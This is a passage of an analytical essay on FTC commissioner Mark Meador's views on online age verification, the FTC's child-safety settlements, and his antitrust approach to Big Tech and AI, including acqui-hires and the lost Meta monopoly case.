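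Meador thinks the usual objection to age checks, that parents should simply "parent better", would apply equally to ID checks at liquor stores, which nobody would abolish for that reason. In his view, age checks make parents' lives easier without taking over their role.

The liquor store comparison is a good answer to "parent better", but it fits poorly with his promise not to replace parents, because a parent can't authorize a 12-year-old to buy cigarettes. An age check that triggers a request for a parent's consent leaves the choice with the family, but a law that bans everyone under 16 takes it away. So Meador's claim is true of some age-check laws and false of others, and he doesn't say which he prefers. At least 25 states had passed laws on the subject by the time of the speech, according to The Record's *FTC commissioner says online age verification ‘offers a better way’*.

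GameStop and AMC are even weaker examples because they follow voluntary industry ratings. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors.

### How the checks work

The simplest method is to check an identity document. The user uploads a driver's license or passport, and the company or a contractor reads the birth date. Meta accepts documents and promises to delete them within 30 days, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). Many people don't want to give a technology company their passport, and many young teenagers don't have an identity document.

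Facial age estimation requires no document. The user records a video selfie, and software estimates their age without needing to identify them. Roblox, a gaming site popular with children, requires this of players who want to chat.

Age inference estimates a user's age from data the platform already has. Instagram's AI uses birthday posts, mentions of school, the ages of a user's friends and the times the user logs in. Someone who is always offline during school hours, for example, is probably of school age. Meador called this one of the best uses for AI. But earlier in the same speech he had condemned companies for studying what makes children anxious and what keeps them on their phones, and age inference depends on much the same tracking. At the workshop, a panelist warned that a company relying on such profiling might process a child's data illegally before it had determined the child's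 age, according to a summary by the Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body.

Meador's preferred safeguard is an independent company that checks a user's age and tells the platform only whether the user is old enough. JD Supra's *Growing Up Fast* describes a "double-blind" model that also keeps the age-checking company from learning which website the user visits. The user proves their age to the company and receives a digital token that confirms, for example, only that the holder is over 18. The user then presents the token to the website, which never learns who they are.

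### Privacy, accuracy and free speech

Meador says the new systems are secure because specialist third parties hold the data. But in October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside customer service contractor. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. A double-blind system would reduce this risk, since a stolen record would not reveal which sites a person had visited, but the provider would still have to delete the documents it had checked.

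Accuracy is a problem mainly near the age limit. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial age estimation on visa photos and found that the best software was wrong by about three years on average. Software with that margin of error can tell a 9-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it cannot reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, which is the distinction COPPA requires. A company can ask for a document when the estimate is close to the limit, but this brings back the privacy problem for those users. Children can also borrow an older sibling's face, phone or token.

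On free speech, Meador says that age verification violates nobody's rights. The Supreme Court agreed about pornography in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), upholding a Texas law by six votes to three. AVN, an adult-industry news outlet, stressed in its report on his speech that the First Amendment still protects such material. That is true for adults, but the Court decided that they have no right to access it without an age check.

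Social media is a harder case because most of its content is lawful for children too. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Inserra and Huddleston (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, urge policymakers in *Online Age Verification Has Guaranteed Costs and Uncertain Benefits* to weigh the costs of such mandates as well as the benefits. The title fairly describes the problem for social media, because everyone has to pass the check, including adults who want to stay anonymous, while the benefit depends on the disputed evidence about harm.

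### What the FTC has done since

COPPA requires parental consent to collect a child's data, but a site may have to collect data to learn that a user is a child. On 25 February 2026, four weeks after the workshop, the commission voted 2-0 for the *Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*, under which the FTC will not bring a COPPA case over data that a general or mixed-audience site collects only to determine age. The site must use the data for nothing else, delete it promptly, keep it secure, tell parents what it collects, and take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to be "reasonably accurate". Sites aimed primarily at children must still treat every user as a child.

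The statement doesn't require anyone to check ages, and it sets no numerical standard for accuracy. General-audience sites still have a reason not to check, because learning that a user is 11 triggers COPPA. The FTC said it would review the COPPA Rule to address age verification. The statement remains in force until the agency withdraws it or amends the rule.

The commission had already written age checks into a settlement with Disney. The FTC alleged that Disney had failed to mark many of its YouTube videos as "Made for Kids", and that YouTube had therefore collected the data of children who watched them and used it for targeted advertising. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million, about an hour of the company's revenue. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, call the other terms more important than the money. For 10 years, Disney must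 review every video it posts to YouTube, but it can stop sooner if YouTube adopts technology that determines users' ages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Disney stressed the case covered only some of its YouTube content and none of its own platforms.

The case against Aylo, which runs Pornhub, relied on Section 5 instead of COPPA. The FTC and Utah alleged that Aylo distributed tens of thousands of videos and images of child sexual abuse and nonconsensual sex while claiming to prohibit them. Under the September 2025 settlement, Aylo must verify that everyone who appears in its videos is an adult who consented, submit to independent audits for 10 years, and pay Utah $5 million. It will owe another $10 million if it breaks the terms, according to East Idaho News' *Pornhub owners will pay $5M penalty in settlement with Utah*. Aylo told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the material predated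 2020 and that the settlement did not substantively change its practices.

Meador called Aylo's conduct "self-evidently unfair" as well as deceptive, which shows he will use the harder unfairness theory when the injury is extreme. But the case protects people who appear in the videos rather than children who watch them. In the Washington Examiner's *FTC commissioner Meador emphasizes protecting children online after porn settlement* (2025), he said that even consensual pornography gravely threatens children and that the case was the first step the FTC's powers allowed. He also backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to prevent and mitigate certain harms to children.

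The states have won the largest settlement, as they did with tobacco. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion, according to ABC News, to resolve claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young people; Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal* puts the sum at $17.1 billion. Meta must strengthen its age checks, submit to regular outside audits and meet targets for how often it mistakes minors for adults. These terms are more specific than anything in the FTC's policy statement. Stonelake (2026), a former Meta employee who is suing the company, argues in *Meta’s Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* that the deal proves such rules are feasible but that a broad legal mandate might not survive constitutional review.

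## Antitrust, Big Tech and competition in AI

A child-safety settlement can change how Meta treats teenagers, but it does not reduce the company's power, which Meador considers a problem in itself. Two weeks after taking office, he explained why in a 33-page essay addressed to fellow conservatives.

### Private power

Meador (2025), in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative*, argues that the conservative belief that "big is bad" in government applies to companies too. In his view, the use of power threatens liberty, whatever its source. A company can't imprison anyone, but it can cut a person off from commerce, speech and even a bank account. He argues that dealing with a monopolist isn't really voluntary, because the customer has nowhere else to go. He finds the same idea in Senator John Sherman, the Republican behind the Sherman Act of 1890, who said that people who wouldn't submit to an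 emperor shouldn't submit to "an autocrat of trade".

The slogan is harsher than Meador's legal position. He grants in the same essay that large companies can be more efficient. In "Antitrust and the Rule of Law" (*American Affairs*, winter 2025), he writes that a company may lawfully be big and may even hold a monopoly it won on the merits, but that it breaks the law when it shuts out rivals to gain or keep that monopoly. He therefore treats size as a reason to watch a company closely but would sue only over misconduct.

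In *Trump's Antitrust Enforcer Says 'Big Is Bad'*, the libertarian magazine Reason rejects the comparison between big companies and big government. It argues that a bigger state leaves less room for personal liberty, but a bigger Walmart or Häagen-Dazs doesn't. That is true of ice cream, which has plenty of sellers, but it is less convincing for a company whose customers have no good alternative, the case Meador has in mind.

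However, some of his examples fit antitrust poorly. He complains that technology companies suppressed criticism of public health authorities during the pandemic, and that banks closed accounts because of customers' opinions. If competing companies each decide to do such things, adding another competitor may not help. Meador says the technology companies often acted in concert, but antitrust law would require evidence that they had agreed to restrain competition.

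### What he takes from each school

The Chicago School, which has dominated conservative antitrust thinking since the 1970s, judges business conduct by its economic effects, usually on price and output. Its most famous lawyer, Robert Bork, argued in 1978 that the only proper goal of antitrust was "consumer welfare". Meador accepts Bork's constitutional argument for a single goal, which is that judges who could weigh low prices against the survival of small shops or the health of democracy would be making political choices that belong to Congress.

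Meador rejects Bork's definition, which also counts gains to a company's owners. Suppose a merger raises prices and costs customers $10 million a year. Of that, $8 million goes to the merged company, and $2 million is lost because some people stop buying. The merger also cuts the company's costs by $5 million. Bork would weigh the company's $13 million gain against the customers' $10 million loss, and the merger would pass with a net gain of $3 million. Meador would count only the customers' loss, and the merger would fail. Economists call his measure consumer surplus.

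Meador uses "consumer" to mean anyone who trades with the company under suspicion. This could be a shopper in a case about supermarket prices, a supplier in a case about a powerful buyer, or a nurse in a case about hospitals that hold down wages. To keep judges from offsetting one group's losses with another's gains, he would count a merger's benefits only if they arise in the same market as the harm and go mainly to consumers. The benefits would also have to be measurable in some way and not reasonably achievable without the merger.

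Meador agrees with Lina Khan and other neo-Brandeisians that concentrated economic power endangers democracy, but he objects to their remedy, which he says would give unelected judges wide discretion to break up industries. He adds that Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice they are named after, never thought size alone was illegal. He also accuses Khan's FTC of abusing its procedures. He says lawyers told him that political appointees had rewritten demands for merger documents minutes before they were sent, without consulting the staff on the case. He doesn't name the mergers, so outsiders can't check this account.

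### Which mistakes to fear

Antitrust enforcers can err by condemning harmless conduct (a false positive) or by sparing harmful conduct (a false negative). The Chicago School worries more about false positives because the practices that antitrust covers often help consumers. An article in Regulation (2025), the Cato Institute's magazine, calls these practices a "mixed bag" that sometimes raises output and sometimes reduces it. Chicago School writers also argue that new competitors will eventually weaken a monopoly that a court wrongly tolerated, whereas a bad precedent can ban a useful practice for decades.

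Meador relies mainly on the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Because Congress wrote "may", he thinks a court should need more certainty to excuse a merger that eliminates competition than to block it. He also cites former Attorney General William Barr, who wrote that entrenched power is much harder to undo than to prevent.

This argument is strong for mergers but weaker against a company that already has a monopoly, because the Sherman Act's ban on monopolizing doesn't contain the word "may". It is also hard to reconcile with his complaint in American Affairs that the Chicago School unfairly favors business and the neo-Brandeisians unfairly favor the government, since a preference for avoiding false negatives favors the government too. Meador answers that Congress chose to write this preference into the law and that courts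 have ignored it.

### Objections about prices, innovation and China

Reason argues that Meador's standard would block efficient mergers and hurt consumers by reducing innovation and productivity. In the example above, Meador would give up a $3 million gain to society to spare customers a $10 million loss. If that gain paid for better products later, customers might have been better off with the merger. Meador would count such future benefits only if the company could show that they were likely and would reach consumers.

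In Marginal Revolution's *The new FTC commissioner Mark Meador*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects to Meador's call in the essay for Congress to pass a law limiting the use of economic evidence. Cowen suspects that Meador dislikes economics because it doesn't judge whether companies are moral. Meador's stated reason is that economic models rest on assumptions that real markets often contradict, so economics should be the "servant, not master" of the law. But his own test requires economists to estimate how much a merger would raise prices.

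In practice, Meador wants to start with what executives say. In *America First Antitrust*, a March 2026 speech to the Bull Moose Institute, Meador (2026) described the FTC's case against Edwards Lifesciences, which tried to buy the only two companies with active clinical trials of a new heart valve treatment. An Edwards executive testified that the company was going to be "a fat kid at the pie store" and take them both. In January 2026, a federal judge blocked Edwards from buying one of the companies, JenaValve. Few executives speak so openly, and others will learn to be more careful.

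ITIF's *Toward a Truly “America First” Antitrust* (2025) defends large companies more generally, arguing that many innovations need very large firms, that American industry has not become meaningfully more concentrated in recent decades, and that overzealous antitrust enforcement caused the United States to lose its lead in copiers, telecommunications equipment and televisions. ITIF wants enforcers to take Chinese competitors into account, for example by defining markets more broadly.

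Meador had answered much of this in May 2025. *Antitrust Myth Busting* (Meador, 2025) says that American companies that warn about China often invest in research partnerships that help it, and that China itself increasingly relies on competition among several companies. It also cites research showing that telecommunications patents rose 19% after the breakup of AT&T in the 1980s. Meador and ITIF could both be right about telecommunications, because a breakup can increase invention across an industry while weakening its biggest manufacturer.

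ITIF's figures on concentration are limited evidence about Big Tech, because an average for the whole economy can stay flat while one company dominates online search. ITIF's argument about size is stronger for AI, where training a leading model requires enormous computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as startups, which supports Meador's argument, but they relied on money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

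### Old law for new technology

In *Antitrust for Digital Markets* (March 2026), Meador named three ways AI could harm competition. Companies could use AI to carry out illegal agreements, such as fixing prices. They could also unduly restrict rivals' access to data and computing power, or use dominance in one market to keep newcomers out of another. He thinks existing antitrust law can deal with all three, and he rejects both "heavy-handed regulation" and automatic deference to large companies.

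Meador prefers antitrust to regulation because he considers antitrust a form of law enforcement. A regulator sets rules for a whole industry in advance, while an antitrust enforcer has to prove that a particular company broke a general law. In Meador's view, successful enforcement also prevents the broken markets that lead politicians to demand regulation. His argument is about market power. Competition won't necessarily make a chatbot safer for a child, and for child safety he relies on consumer protection law.

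Meador argues that AI's rapid change makes delay in antitrust enforcement more dangerous, because an early advantage in data or users can grow quickly and become hard to reverse. He is answering the usual objection that AI changes too fast for lawsuits that take years. He wants more money for the agencies and thinks AI could speed up document review and economic analysis. His 2025 essay also proposed a faster route to the Supreme Court for important cases.

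Meador's "established principles" may help him less than he hopes on data and computing power. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to share what it owns with competitors. A cloud company that refuses to rent chips to a rival AI developer could rely on that ruling. The FTC would have a better case if the company had signed contracts that stopped developers from using other clouds. An FTC staff report from January 2025, before Meador joined, found that some cloud companies' investments in AI developers required the developers to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. Meador wants the FTC to seek reversals of precedents that it finds harmful to competition, so some of the principles he calls established are ones that courts have moved away from.

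Meador has a similar worry about companies that control both a platform and products that run on it. He said such a company can design its rankings, interfaces and data flows to favor its own products. Apple and Google fit that description for AI apps, since they run the main smartphone app stores and offer their own AI assistants, although he didn't name them when he made the point.

### Acqui-hires

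Meador's most specific concern about AI is the acqui-hire, in which a large company hires a startup's key people, and often licenses its technology, instead of buying the startup. In *Keynote Address* (Meador, 2026), delivered in Palo Alto that January, he said that many such deals in 2025 had helped some of the most powerful technology companies consolidate their power further. He didn't name any of them.

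Google's deal with Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for writing software, is an example. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, but the purchase fell through. On 11 July 2025 Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their researchers. Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion in license fees and compensation. Its license to Windsurf's technology was nonexclusive, and it took no shares in the company and no control over it. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees stayed, and three days later another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company.

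An ordinary purchase at that price would have been about 19 times the 2025 threshold above which companies generally had to notify the government. But the notification law covers purchases of shares, other ownership interests and assets. Hiring people doesn't fall into any of these categories, and a nonexclusive license generally doesn't count as an asset purchase. A deal like Google's can therefore close without the usual waiting period, however much it costs. Filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Google notified the agencies anyway.

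Meador fears that a potential rival will disappear and a dominant company will absorb its abilities. He also cites research warning that a company may hire experts just to keep them from competitors, which he calls "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". He wants the FTC to look past a deal's form and consider how it affects innovation and other companies' access to talent. Britain's competition authority did this in 2024, when it decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at Inflection, another AI startup, counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal.

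The Windsurf deal only partly supports Meador. Windsurf lost its leaders, but its product survived under a new owner and other companies could still license its technology. Google was also trying to catch up in AI coding tools, so the deal may have strengthened competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. The engineers also had a right to change jobs. In his Bull Moose speech, Meador praised the FTC for acting against a pet cremation company that had bound nearly 1,800 workers to noncompete agreements, so he can't easily object when AI researchers leave for another employer. His strongest case would be against a deal whose terms also prevent the startup from continuing or the staff from later working for a rival.

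Reason warns that cracking down on Big Tech's acquisitions would reduce the rewards of founding a startup. Meador replies that founders can sell shares to the public or sell to a company that isn't dominant. He adds that when everyone expects to sell to a giant, investors fund features that suit the giant instead of products that could replace it. Both effects are plausible, but the dominant company is often the highest bidder, so excluding it would cost some founders money.

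### The loss against Meta

The FTC lost its biggest case against a technology company in Meador's time on 18 November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The agency had sued in 2020, arguing that Meta kept an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and the trial began two days before Meador took office. The FTC claimed that Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025) reports that the court found the agency had proved neither that this was the right market nor that Meta currently had monopoly power. The court counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, and in that larger market Meta did not appear to be a monopolist.

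In 2022, Boasberg had let the case continue but warned that the FTC might face "a tall task" in proving it, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. Associated Press' *FTC says it will appeal Meta antitrust decision* (2026) contrasts Meta's win with two rulings that Google held illegal monopolies in search and online advertising.

In Palo Alto, Meador addressed the ruling and said it was "rather generous" to call YouTube and TikTok social media, because most of their users create nothing and just scroll through short videos, which he called a new kind of TV. This comparison would support the FTC if people used Meta's apps mainly to talk to friends, since a television channel doesn't compete with an app for that. But people now use Meta's apps in much the same way as YouTube and TikTok. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make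 up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If TikTok is television, Instagram largely is too, and the two compete.

The FTC announced its appeal five days after that speech, on 20 January 2026. The FTC argues, among other things, that it only had to prove that Meta had a monopoly when the case was filed, as MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta* reports. If it must instead prove a monopoly at the time of trial, any company in a fast-changing market can benefit from delay. The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

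### Breakups and smaller remedies

An FTC win could have forced Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Meador doesn't consider such structural remedies extreme. When a company has locked in its users and shut out its rivals, he says, rules about future behavior may not be enough to restore competition. Besides AT&T, he cites General Electric, which split itself into three companies. GE is a weak example because it did so voluntarily and its jet engine, energy and medical businesses had little to do with one another. Separating Instagram from Meta would mean dividing shared advertising systems and staff against the company's will.

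Courts are also cautious. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

Meador is often willing to settle merger cases. In his March 2026 speech he criticized the Biden administration for resisting settlements and praised several recent ones, including the FTC settlement that let Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, buy the engineering software company Ansys for about $35 billion on condition that the two companies sold several overlapping products. Meador said the central question was whether such sales could "fully restore competition", and that any meaningful doubt should count against the merger. Under this demanding test, most of a very large deal can still go through.

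### Barthold's criticism

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, heard the Palo Alto speech and accused Meador of hypocrisy. Barthold argues in Techdirt's *Can You Trust Mark Meador?* that Meador wants to replace the consumer welfare standard with a "moral-welfare standard", under which the FTC would push markets to offer what people are supposed to want.

In the speech, Meador mocked Apple's new interface, Google's AI search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot, and warned that AI could produce "endless carousels of slop". His remedy was competition rather than an FTC ban. He said competition produces the innovations people actually want, and pointed out that some people pay 99 cents for an app that hides Google's AI summaries. This argument from consumer choice fails for short videos. TikTok became popular by competing successfully for people's attention, so more competition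 could easily produce more of what Meador dislikes.

Meador's legal test doesn't support Barthold's charge either, since he wants courts to look at consumer surplus and leave moral goals to Congress. The criticism applies better to the choice of cases. A commissioner helps decide which companies to investigate, and Meador's 2025 essay ends by accusing powerful companies of waging "open war" on the country's moral values.

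Barthold also finds the speech's call for apolitical enforcement hard to reconcile with the FTC's record. Meador said antitrust enforcement is not a weapon against "politically disfavored economic sectors". Barthold points to the investigation of Media Matters, the inquiry into alleged censorship by social media companies, and the settlement that let the advertising firms Omnicom and IPG merge but restricted the merged company's ability to withhold advertising from publishers because of their views. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, has gone to court over the settlement and an FTC investigation, and appeals judges questioned its lawyer about the harm these actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

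These examples are good evidence against the FTC but weaker evidence against Meador, because Barthold doesn't report how Meador voted on any of them. Barthold also exaggerates when he calls the Palo Alto speech mild. Meador told a Silicon Valley audience that large incumbents were responsible for "the degradation of innovation", which is gentler than comparing them to tobacco companies but still critical.

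Meador's other speeches support the charge better. In *Antitrust's Populist Soul*, from September 2025, Meador (2025) said that antitrust "isn't a partisan football", then placed it at the heart of President Trump's "pro-worker agenda" and said he was honored to serve that mission. A president can lawfully set broad priorities, and enforcing the law in every industry would be consistent with both statements. But Meador told his Palo Alto audience that the FTC doesn't follow the political winds, and eight months later he welcomed a Supreme Court ruling that lets the president fire any commissioner who resists political pressure.
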